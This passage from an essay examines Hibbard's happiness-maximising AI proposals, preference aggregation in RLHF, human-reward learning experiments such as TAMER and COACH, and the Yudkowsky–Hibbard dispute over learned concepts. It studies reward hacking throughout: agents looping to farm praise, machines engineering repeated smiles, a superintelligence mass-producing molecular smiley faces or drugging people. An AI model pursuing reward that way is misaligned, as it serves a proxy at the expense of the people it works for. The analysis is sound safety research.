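Suppose each person's happiness can be measured as a number. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) states the classical utilitarian rule as maximising the total expected utility of everyone affected. Another rule maximises the mean. The two rules always rank outcomes the same way when the number of people is fixed, but can differ when it changes. If three people score 9, 9 and −6 on a scale from −10 to 10, adding a fourth at 1 raises the total from 12 to 13 but lowers the mean from 4 to 3.25.

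In 2005, Hibbard wanted a third rule: maximise the happiness of the least happy person. He took it from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose the distribution of wealth that did the most for the worst off. Hibbard hoped the rule would prevent a majority from oppressing a minority. In the group of three, it directs all effort to the person at −6, whereas the total and the mean both rank giving one point to each of the two happy people above giving one point to him.

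Now let the unhappy man die.

| | Total | Mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three alive | 12 | 4 | −6 |
| He dies and drops out of the count | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| He dies and counts at −10 | 8 | 2.67 | −10 |

If people who die are no longer counted, a death can improve the result under every rule, but the rules differ on whose death does so. The total rises only when the person scored below zero. The mean rises when anyone below average dies, so a fairly contented man at 5 among people at 9 is also at risk. Under the least-happy rule, the result improves when the person with the lowest score dies, however happy that person was.

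Hibbard's fix was to keep counting people after death "at the maximal unhappy value". The bottom row shows that killing the man then no longer raises the score. But a death now lowers the total by 19 points if the person was at 9 and by only 4 if the person was at −6, so a machine that follows the total or the mean, and can rescue only one of two people from a fire, will save the happier one. The fix also makes death as bad as the worst possible suffering. If a dying patient at −9 begs for treatment to stop, granting her request would lower the score by a point, so the machine has a reason to refuse. Hibbard acknowledged that euthanasia is a political question, but setting the value of death at −10 already decides it.

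The patch works worst when combined with the least-happy rule, which the 2005 essay also proposes. After the first death, the lowest score is permanently −10. No action can raise it, so the rule ranks all actions equally. By 2014 Hibbard had given this as one reason for dropping the rule.

A living person can have nearly the same effect. Hibbard raised the case of someone whom illness has left inconsolably unhappy. If the man at −6 stays at −6 whatever anyone does, the other two can fall from 9 to −5 without changing the lowest score, so the machine would ignore them. Hibbard hoped that a superintelligence would find nobody inconsolable, but that depends on medicine and doesn't fix the rule. Economists' standard fix is to break ties by comparing the next-lowest scores. The machine could then help the others, though the smallest gain for the worst-off person would still outweigh any gain for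 everyone else. Part of the problem comes from applying Rawls's idea to happiness, because society can give a person a full share of income and liberty even when it can't make him happy.

The 2014 book settles on a compromise. Each person $d$ on a list $D$ gives a possible future a score $u_d$ between 0 and 1, the dead count as 0, and the machine maximises

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} f(u_d),$$

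where $f$ is a curve that keeps rising but flattens out. Take $f(u) = (3u - u^2)/2$. On the new scale, 9 becomes 0.95 and −6 becomes 0.2, and one old point is worth 0.05. An extra point for the unhappy man adds about 0.064 to the sum, and an extra point for one of the others adds about 0.026. He counts for more than twice as much at the margin, and if nobody can help him the machine still helps them. Hibbard compared $f$ to progressive taxation. The comparison is apt, because nothing in the mathematics says how steep the curve should be.

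He conceded that there is no rigorous basis for adding one person's numbers to another's. He gave everyone the same range, 0 to 1, as his version of one person, one vote. He added the numbers anyway, reasoning that a machine unable to combine values could serve only one person, who would then be a dictator.

### What pooled comparisons compute

In RLHF, an observer usually sees two answers and picks the better one. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* gives the example of two chatbots that wrote short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no correct choice, and observers will disagree. Developers commonly pool all the choices and fit a single reward model to them, so the fitting procedure has to resolve the disagreements.

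Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how. They call anything that affects an observer's choice but is missing from the training data *hidden context*. The observer's identity is one example, and her mood is another. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, with $p(a,a) = \tfrac12$. The standard method fits a score to each option so that larger gaps in score predict more lopsided choices. Given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, and a model free to assign any scores, they prove that the learned scores rank the options in the same order as

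$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options. This is the *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Developers who pool their observers are therefore running an election, whether or not they meant to.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admission. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20 per cent gain 10, mentioning the grant is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ units on average. But answers that mention it lose four comparisons in five, so training on the reward model leads the chatbot to leave it out. A comparison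 records which answer somebody preferred but not how much it mattered to them. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from such data, however much there is.

Borda elections also reward lying. Suppose five people train the household robot by comparing three Sunday jobs. Three of them rank tidying first, then cooking, then gardening. The other two rank cooking first, then tidying, then gardening. Tidying scores $(0.5 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.70$ and cooking scores $(0.5 + 0.4 + 1)/3 \approx 0.63$, so the robot tidies. If the two now pretend to prefer gardening to tidying, tidying falls to 0.57, cooking stays at 0.63, and the robot cooks. The two get their favourite job, even though a majority prefers tidying to each of the others.

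As a partial remedy, the researchers had the reward model predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide spread signals disagreement. The researchers tested this on data in which some observers had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The answers themselves explained 0.53 of the variation in the mixed data, against 0.89 and 0.77 in the two halves separately, so the method detected the hidden difference. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25.1 per cent of cases. A version of the new model that judged each answer by the bottom of its spread did so in 13.4 per cent, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 for the ordinary model. The test covered only the reward models' rankings, not chatbots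 trained on them.

Judging an answer by the low end of its range of evaluations is close to Hibbard's least-happy rule and has a similar weakness. A small group that objects to everything can lower the score of every answer. The method shows that observers disagree, but someone must still decide whose objection should prevail.

One person's labels can also disagree with each other, because her preferences may shift over a long run of examples, as Lambert points out. Instructions can hide disagreement. The workers who ranked scenarios for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* had to answer as a typical person from the United States would, which makes the data more consistent but excludes the views of most of the world's people.

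### A machine that learns its owners' values perfectly

In 2012 Hibbard told Muehlhauser that he had come to worry less about a machine that exterminates people because it can't learn their values, and more about one that accurately learns the values of its rich and powerful owners and dominates everyone else for their benefit. A small change to his formula could allow this, because every step of the calculation still works if the list $D$ contains only one name.

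Unusually, better engineering makes this objection stronger, because a more accurate recogniser or a richer theory of value serves a narrow group of owners as well as it would serve humanity. In the 2014 book, Hibbard adds two reasons to expect such owners to stay in power. Once wealth can buy intelligence, and intelligence brings in more wealth, the gap between people keeps growing. A small group with intelligent weapons could also rule by force without relying on citizen soldiers, who can refuse.

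Muehlhauser shared the fear but was just as worried about well-meaning builders who underestimate unintended consequences. A reader of the dialogue was less worried, arguing that people care about strangers at least a little, so a machine that devoted even a thousandth of one per cent of its resources to the rest of humanity would be vastly better than one with no human values at all. This argument may hold for indifferent owners, but it fails for owners who hate some of the people outside the list, and Hibbard's remarks on group hatred suggest that he expected some owners to feel that way.

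One response is to have many systems, each following norms that the people it affects have agreed on, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend. Hibbard described his political instincts as somewhat libertarian, but he leaned towards one system serving everyone. He feared that powerful systems in competition would be dangerous to people and that nobody could easily enforce safety limits on them. With a single system, choosing the members of $D$ becomes the most important political decision. Hibbard wanted openness about the design, public education and a movement for regulation, so that everyone would have a say in that decision. In his own design, the first version of $D$ is a list that the machine's designers may draw up.

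## How people have given reward directly to learning machines

Researchers were already training machines with human feedback on a small scale in 2001, the year of Hibbard's first column. That year, Charles Isbell and colleagues presented a program that learned how to behave in an online chat room from its users' feedback. Others later trained robots, a controller for a prosthetic arm and a Tetris-playing program. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call the method "interactive shaping", in which a person watches an agent and rewards it by keyboard, mouse or voice, and the agent learns from the resulting numbers.

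These experiments show what ordinary people do when they control a reward signal, which Hibbard had to guess. However, none of the machines was close to superintelligent, and nobody rewarded them for human happiness.

### What people do with a reward button

Most early systems treated a person's reward like any other reward, as a score for what the agent had just done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested whether people use reward that way. They asked 18 participants to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring, filling a tray and putting it in the oven. Participants dragged the mouse up to give a positive reward or down to give a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1, but couldn't give orders. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about it, but the learning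 algorithm ignored the clicks and applied every reward to the whole situation.

All but one of the participants succeeded, but many also used the reward to suggest what the robot should do next, although the instructions described the messages as feedback. The clearest cases occurred when the robot stood facing the shelf with an empty bowl or tray still on it. A positive message about the bowl could only mean "pick that up", and 15 of the 18 participants sent messages of this kind. The algorithm applied them to the robot's last action, which might have been putting down the eggs. Nobody misjudged anything, and the computer transmitted the number correctly, but the learning rule did not use the number as the observer meant it. None of the household robot's mishaps involved this kind of error. The researchers later gave the robot a way to use guidance.

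People also gave more praise than blame, with 69.8 per cent of rewards positive on average. Most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot did little right, so its progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Several said they thought the robot would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people stopped giving negative rewards because these seemed to have no effect.

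Participants changed their methods as they formed a theory of how the robot learned. Many tried the object clicks, noticed that they made no difference and stopped using them. Participants also gave more and more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, and some said in interviews that they had realised their feedback was helping. The same behaviour could therefore earn a different reward late in training because the observer's understanding of the learner had changed.

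People also gave more praise than criticism in other experiments. Knox and Stone pooled the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents never learned to clear even ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave them more positive than negative reward.

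### TAMER

Much of this evidence comes from work on TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed it at the University of Texas at Austin so that people who know a task but can't program could teach it to a machine. TAMER learns to predict the observer's reward and takes the action with the highest predicted reward, rather than trying to accumulate reward over time.

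TAMER has three parts. The first deals with delay, since people press the key a fraction of a second after the action they mean to judge, by which time a fast agent has done several other things. TAMER spreads each reward over the recent actions, weighting each by how likely it is to be the one the observer meant. The second part fits a model $\hat{R}_H(s,a)$, which predicts the human reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the shared-out rewards as the correct answers. The third part chooses

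$$a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{R}_H(s,a),$$

the action with the highest predicted reward in the current state.

Suppose the household robot is holding a toy and has learned to expect a reward of 0.8 for putting it in the box and −0.6 for pushing it under the sofa. It puts the toy in the box because that action has the higher expected reward. It doesn't calculate what will happen afterwards, so its discount rate $\gamma$ is in effect 0, and it relies on the observer to look ahead. For example, a person who praises a Tetris move has already considered how it affects the next ten pieces.

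In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), agents given reward by people learned to clear an average of more than 50 lines by their third game of Tetris, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without human help. A later version, Deep TAMER, uses a deep neural network for the reward model. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes how Deep TAMER's developers compared the trained agent with its human trainers. Researchers have also combined human reward with reward from the task, for instance by training two agents in parallel and averaging their policies.

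TAMER therefore needs an observer who can tell a good move from a bad one when the agent makes it. Hibbard wanted the machine itself to look ahead and give heavy weight to the distant future, but experiments on human reward reveal a problem with that.

### Praise that keeps an agent from finishing

Suppose an observer is teaching a robot to walk to a goal five steps away. She gives +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and the session ends when the robot arrives. Walking straight to the goal earns 5. Alternating one step forward and one step back for 60 steps earns $30 \times 1 - 30 \times 0.5 = 15$, and the robot never arrives. Although each reward is sensible on its own, together they encourage the robot to pace back and forth instead of reaching the goal.

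The discount rate determines whether the robot falls into this loop. When it stands one step from the goal, stepping in earns 1 and ends the session. If it instead keeps stepping back and then forward again, its discounted return is

$$-0.5 + \gamma - 0.5\gamma^2 + \gamma^3 - \cdots = \frac{\gamma - 0.5}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

| $\gamma$ | Step into the goal | Turn back and pace forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
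| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 0.998 | 1 | 124.6 |

A short-sighted robot compares only the next two rewards, 1 and −0.5, and walks in. Above a $\gamma$ of about 0.82, it turns back at the doorstep. The $\gamma$ in the last row is roughly what a machine taking one step per day would need to give next year substantial weight. At that value, a bonus for arriving would have to be worth more than 124 steps of praise to stop the robot from turning back, and at $\gamma = 1$ no finite bonus is large enough.

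The observer could prevent the loop by punishing every step back at least as much as she rewards a step forward. In a task with many routes, her punishments would have to at least cancel her rewards on every path that returns to its starting point. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named such loops the "positive circuits" problem and doubted that people could naturally reward an agent in a way that avoids them, because people praise so readily.

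They tested the idea using reward models from 19 people who had trained the simulated car with TAMER. New agents learned from these models at different discount rates. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. The failing agents nonetheless collected more predicted human reward than the successful ones. The researchers watched five agents trained at $\gamma = 1$, and all five were going round in circuits.

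Those 19 people had trained short-sighted agents, so they might have rewarded a far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore recruited online workers to teach a simulated robot to find water in a small maze, with a different discount rate for each group. Performance again fell as $\gamma$ rose. For 35 of the 42 participants, the learned reward model contained at least one loop that the robot could repeat for unlimited reward at $\gamma = 1$. People adapted to some extent, and at 0.99 and above most gave more punishment than praise. One participant in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." Half of those who mostly punished still created such a loop.

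Earlier projects had avoided the worst of this by discounting future reward heavily, without explaining the choice. The chat-room program used a $\gamma$ of 0.7 and Sophie used 0.75, whereas agents with a programmed reward rarely use less than 0.9. The prosthetic arm used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13 per cent of an immediate one.

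### Getting long-term learning to work

A low discount rate $\gamma$ avoids loops, but the agent then learns only which actions its observer likes, not what they are for. Knox and Stone found a way to keep a high rate in the maze. When the robot reached the water, the program sent it back to the start and let it keep earning reward, so finishing no longer ended its rewards. In the walking example at $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that reaches the goal and sets out again earns +1 at every step, for a return of 100, so pacing no longer earns more than walking to the goal.

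With this change, robots succeeded in the maze about equally often at every discount rate below 1. To test whether the successful robots had learned more than a route, the researchers placed each one at ten positions away from its usual path. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of 19 robots reached the water from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual path near the end, nine of the 19 found another way, but no robot trained at a rate below 0.9 did. This supports part of Hibbard's case for long-term weighting, because an agent that learns the purpose behind people's rewards can cope with situations they never judged, and might find better methods than they know.

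The repair depends on favourable conditions. The maze had only 30 positions, and the program recalculated the value of all of them about 40 times per step. No program can do this for a realistic task, so the researchers also tried a version that mostly updated positions near the robot. Half of those robots needed 250 steps or more to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the original version. Knox and Stone suspect that praise gave familiar places positive values while unexplored ones stayed at zero, so the robots kept returning to the familiar ones.

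The repair also requires that finishing one job leads to another chance to earn reward. Suppose the household robot gets +1 for each toy it puts away and −0.5 for each toy it takes out. Once the room is tidy, doing nothing earns nothing, while taking out a toy and putting it back earns a net reward at any $\gamma$ above 0.5. The owner can remove this incentive by rewarding the state of the room instead of each act of tidying. Hibbard's reward is also based on a state, since it depends on how happy people are. A machine could still earn more reward by making people unhappy and then happy again if their expressions respond more to improvement than to how well things are going.

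### Feedback relative to current behaviour

People respond to improvement when they judge behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was bad, alright or good at this, and its first two attempts matched that description. On the third attempt, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

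Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third attempt was identical for everyone, but its average rating depended on how the dog had behaved before. People whose dog had been bad praised the step mildly, with an average of 9.8. People whose dog had been alright or good scolded the dog for it, with averages of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively. The group with the bad dog differed clearly from the other two.

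This finding contradicts an assumption in TAMER, which expects the same action in the same state to deserve the same reward throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human feedback is closer to what reinforcement learning theory calls the *advantage*:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return if it follows $\pi$ from $s$ onward. The difference is how much better or worse $a$ is than what the agent normally does.

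Suppose three actions have returns of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent almost always takes the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 5, and an observer who follows the formula praises it. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −5, and she scolds it. The advantage of the best action shrinks towards 0 as the agent takes it more often, so she can stop commenting on it. When a person stops praising good behaviour, she may have got bored, or she may have come to expect it.

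Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses the feedback $f$ directly to adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}.$$

In COACH, positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average under the agent's current policy, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. COACH does not maximize total positive feedback, so it does not encourage the agent to pace in front of a goal to collect more praise. But like TAMER, it relies on the observer to judge long-term effects, and she can estimate the agent's current policy only by watching the agent.

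The researchers tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. A person with a games controller taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that had to be taught in stages. It also tended to forget what it had learned. To show why, the researchers rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then later rewarded it just once for staying. The single reward lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

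The person with the controller was one of the paper's authors and used teaching strategies that COACH was designed to support. The trial therefore shows that the method can work, but not how well untrained people would do with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks.

If facial expressions also respond to change, they are a poor measure of the long-term satisfaction that Hibbard wanted. People might smile when the machine repairs the heating, then show nothing all winter while it keeps the house warm. A machine that adds up smiles would then get more reward if the heating often broke down and was promptly repaired than if it worked reliably. The dog experiment measured deliberate judgements of an animal's performance, so it doesn't show whether happiness also depends on change.

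### Learning from faces

A few experiments have replaced the button with people's expressions, which brings them closer to Hibbard's 2001 design. In *Learning via Social Awareness*, Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2018) recorded the faces of a small group of people looking at simple sketches drawn by a neural network. They then trained a second network to steer the first towards sketches predicted to produce more positive expressions. In separate evaluations, people rated the new sketches more highly and reacted to them with more positive expressions.

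Yuchen Cui and colleagues (2020) developed a more general method in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. It has two stages, much like Hibbard's design. In the first, participants watched an agent do a task imperfectly while a camera recorded their faces. The researchers knew how much reward each event in the task was worth, so they could train a network to infer it from the reactions. In the second, they used the network as a source of feedback. It could rank events in the task from recorded faces, improve the agent's behaviour from live reactions, and help to evaluate a robot arm's movements in a task the network hadn't been trained on.

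TAMER also has a facial version. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 561 participants trained an agent to play a version of the video game Super Mario, and the researchers tested how well a network could predict positive and negative feedback from the participants' faces. Predictions improved when participants had been told to use facial expressions. A simulation then suggested that an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone. The improvement from instructing participants suggests that faces are easier to read when people are deliberately sending a message, which is a difficulty for Hibbard, who wanted unprompted reactions.

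These experiments support his modest claim that a program can learn to read approval from faces and use it as reward. In each case, though, the observer was looking at one thing and reacted to it within seconds, which made credit assignment easy. The researchers also measured reactions to drawings and games, not satisfaction with life. A machine would need years of data to learn which of its actions make people satisfied with their lives.

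### When the observers leave

People can't watch a machine forever. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated what happens when they stop. Their agent moved about a small grid, receiving a tiny penalty for each step forward and a reward from a program acting as its "caregiver" whenever it reached a green square. After 6,000 episodes, the researchers removed the caregiver but let the agent keep learning. The agent soon stopped going to the square, because moving was still penalized and arriving no longer brought any reward.

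A second agent had used the caregiver's rewards to train an internal reward model, which supplied rewards after the caregiver left. The agent still reached the square as often as one that had kept its caregiver. After training with only one obstacle, it could also keep learning in grids with five, where it performed about as well as an agent receiving the real rewards. Hibbard's hard-wired recogniser would play a similar role, since it could supply rewards long after the experts had finished training it.

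This success depended on how well the internal reward model had learned. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the agent visited the square less often. In one example, it had learned to follow a loop that the reward model scored highly but that never reached the square.

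## Which concept the machine learns from approved examples

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent kept repeating its loop because its reward model had learned something other than what the caregiver rewarded. In a 2006 draft of a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky argued that Hibbard's machine would fail in much the same way, with far worse results. He used the 2001 column as his example of a technical failure.

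*Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes the passage by Yudkowsky that offended Hibbard. In it, experts train a neural network to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people, and Yudkowsky asks whether the network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a human smile. If it did, a superintelligence that took its reward from the network could get the most reward by covering the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. The experts label every picture correctly and nobody interferes with the reward signal, but the machine still learns a concept they didn't mean.

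### Why examples don't settle the concept

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of his argument in *Magical Categories* (2008), which illustrates it with a story about the US Army. In it, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network sorted these correctly, along with another 100 that the researchers had held back, but it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The held-back photographs couldn't expose the mistake because they had the same flaw.

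Yudkowsky called this a parable that might not be true, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that it probably never happened, so the story is not evidence about real networks. It may have originated in a recollection by the computer scientist Ed Fredkin, quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*. Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had pointed out to the speaker that the picture with tanks was sunny and the other one cloudy. His version reverses the weather, and he only suggested that the network had learned brightness.

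The argument works without it. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. For this purpose a concept is any way of sorting all the images into smiles and non-smiles. Each image can go either way, which gives

$$2^{2^{65536}}$$

possible concepts.

In a smaller case, a strip of three pixels, there are 8 possible images and $2^8 = 256$ concepts. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, so labels on five images leave $2^3 = 8$. Each of the three unlabelled images is a "smile" under four of those concepts and "not a smile" under the other four. The same even split occurs at any size, so labels alone give no guidance about an unlabelled image. A learner can generalise only because it favours some concepts over others before it sees any data, a tendency researchers call its *inductive bias*.

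Yudkowsky made up a small set of training examples and two ways of extending them:

| Item | Label in training | Sorting the builders want | Another sorting that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| A fourth smile | None | Smile | Smile |
| New frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |
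| Molecular smiley faces | None | Not a smile | Smile |

Both sortings agree with every label. The machine's inductive bias decides between them, and the builders may not know what that bias is.

This proves that examples are never enough by themselves, but not that any particular machine will choose the bad sorting, since the same counting argument applies to recognising cats, which machines now do well, and to a child learning the word "smile". Yudkowsky expected trouble with happiness in particular because the boundaries of such concepts depend on what people care about. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although she is only paint. The same person would reject painted smiles when describing what a superintelligence should produce.

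New technology also creates cases that no earlier label could have covered. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a long legal fight. A machine trained on examples of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't learn whether withdrawing her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case had never affected a label.

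A powerful machine is also likely to produce the cases that training missed. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explains why using the example of happy-looking, human-shaped things, which can vary in number, size and moral worth. Nearly all such things in history have been people roughly two metres tall, so ordinary examples contain almost no information about ones that are small or have no moral worth. A machine that maximises only the number will make each one as small as it can, using as few resources as possible. A tonne of material is enough for about 14 adults or a million one-gram dolls. Builders could add a rule that the emotions must come from real humans, but the machine would still be maximising the same count and might drug people to raise it. If the builders forbid drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains.

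Soares describes another way a concept can fail, even if the machine first learned it correctly. Suppose programmers want a machine to make diamond, and they define the goal in terms of the carbon atoms in its model of the world. When the machine discovers nuclear physics, it replaces the atoms in its model with protons, neutrons and electrons. The part of the program that looks for carbon no longer finds any, and the machine becomes indifferent to almost everything it could do. A happiness recogniser that looked for people in the machine's model could fail in the same way if a better model described the world as cells or molecules.

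### Hibbard's replies

Hibbard thought the smiley-face scenario contradicted itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny picture from a human face. He wrote that even the simple networks of the day could learn that difference, and that face-recognition systems were already picking out individuals in surveillance video. He expected recognisers to be more accurate than people by the time anyone could build a superintelligence.

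Hibbard also objected that he had never proposed the one algorithm Yudkowsky attacked, the feed-forward neural network. In a message of June 2006, he described reinforcement learning as a problem that many algorithms might solve. He counted evolution as an example, because survival reinforces some mutations, and science as another, because successful predictions reinforce some theories. He believed that human brains also learn by reinforcement. If they do, and people can still agree on what a human is, then reinforcement can't be what prevents a machine from agreeing with them. He argued that if reinforcement learning can't produce intelligence, nobody needs to fear a machine built on it, and that if it can, Yudkowsky needed a general argument that the result must be unfriendly, rather than a parable about tanks.

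Hibbard's best reply was that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify things as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. People already depend on such agreement among themselves all the time. He conceded that people disagree about borderline cases, so no machine could match everyone. But he thought the consensus on molecular smiley faces was clear, since nobody takes one for a human. This reply does address the table above, because under the two-layer design people can supply the missing label when the case comes up, so the machine doesn't have to guess it from three smiles.

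The appeal to a general framework is much weaker, because a description that covers even evolution is too broad to predict which concept a particular learner will acquire. Evolution is also an awkward example for Hibbard, because it reinforced reproduction for hundreds of millions of years and still produced people who use contraceptives.

### Telling things apart, classifying them and caring

Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard had conflated two abilities. A program can discriminate between two photographs by comparing their pixels and finding a difference, but to classify them it has to decide whether both belong under "smile", which the pictures alone don't determine. If the Army had wanted a weather detector and had supplied the same photographs with the same labels, a network that learned to find tanks would have looked like the stupid one. Yudkowsky held that even a network the size of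 a galaxy could have made the same mistake, because it is a mistake only relative to what the programmers had in mind. Hibbard partly conceded the point and agreed that a machine should "classify in the same way humans do", which he thought was better wording than his own.

Yudkowsky also denied that a clever machine would notice the error and correct it. "The AI *is* the code", he wrote, meaning that the recogniser is part of the machine, not an instruction it can review and reject. A superintelligence might understand exactly what Hibbard meant by happiness, but its reward would still depend on what the recogniser computed.

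He expected the error to stay hidden until it was too late. A young machine can't build molecular smiley faces, so no observer sees one and marks it as wrong. Once the machine can build them, the reward from an immense number of tiny smiles outweighs the effect of a few people frowning. He thought reinforcing agreement would only raise the same difficulty, because a machine that seeks agreement could mass-produce tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" if its concept of agreement happens to include them.

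The argument resumed in 2012 in the Muehlhauser and Hibbard dialogue, where Hibbard said that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity must be intelligent enough to learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed but answered that "capability does not imply motivation". He compared getting the first superintelligence to adopt human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Hibbard replied that he had no proof of a solution and that he and Muehlhauser had different intuitions. Soares reports that Hibbard had by then acknowledged the flaw in his 2001 suggestion.

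Hibbard's claim was about what machines can learn, but his critics increasingly focused on what machines will pursue. Later evidence supports both claims, so each side can feel vindicated.

### What language models changed

Matthew Barnett reopened the question in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. He criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Barnett distinguished a machine that merely understands human values, and might lie about them or keep silent, from a function that people can query to find out how good an outcome is. MIRI's researchers had treated building such a function as a hard problem in its own right. Barnett thought GPT-4 had come close to solving it, at least in text and to the standard of an average person.

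Barnett used MIRI's own examples. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for his mother to be out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron. GPT-4 generally does what a user intends, not what the words literally allow, so Barnett concluded that MIRI should consider alignment somewhat easier than it had before.

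Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected superintelligences to have trouble modelling reality accurately. Barnett quotes Soares recalling people saying that of course an AI could work out what humans value by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett accepted that GPT-4 might not care about human values, but denied that his opponents had only ever worried about whether an AI would care.

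On the history, Barnett has a good case. *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as "one of communication", of conveying boundaries such as "good" that no set of training data can fully mark out. Chatbots now convey such boundaries fairly well in ordinary cases, and one that is asked whether a galaxy of molecular smiley faces contains happy people will say that it doesn't. Their inductive bias came from an enormous quantity of human writing, which neither man had considered in 2006. Yudkowsky's essay also mocked the idea of training a neural network on won and lost games until it could play chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero later learned superb chess from the results of games against itself, though it used search as well. (The rules of chess decide exactly who has won, so AlphaZero never faced an unlabelled borderline case.)

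It is less clear that such a model could safely serve as the value function of a powerful machine, as Barnett imagined. Suppose the model badly overrates one plan in a million. A person who asks it about ten plans will almost certainly never notice. A machine that searches a billion plans for the highest score will find about a thousand overrated ones, and it will choose one of them if the error raises its score above that of every correctly rated plan. Good answers to ordinary questions are little evidence of how the model would rate that plan. Barnett and some of his critics also disagree about what "human values" means. Barnett meant the judgements people give when asked, while these critics meant the conclusions people would reach after much longer reflection. A chatbot's everyday answers are weaker evidence about those conclusions.

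### The right reward and the wrong goal

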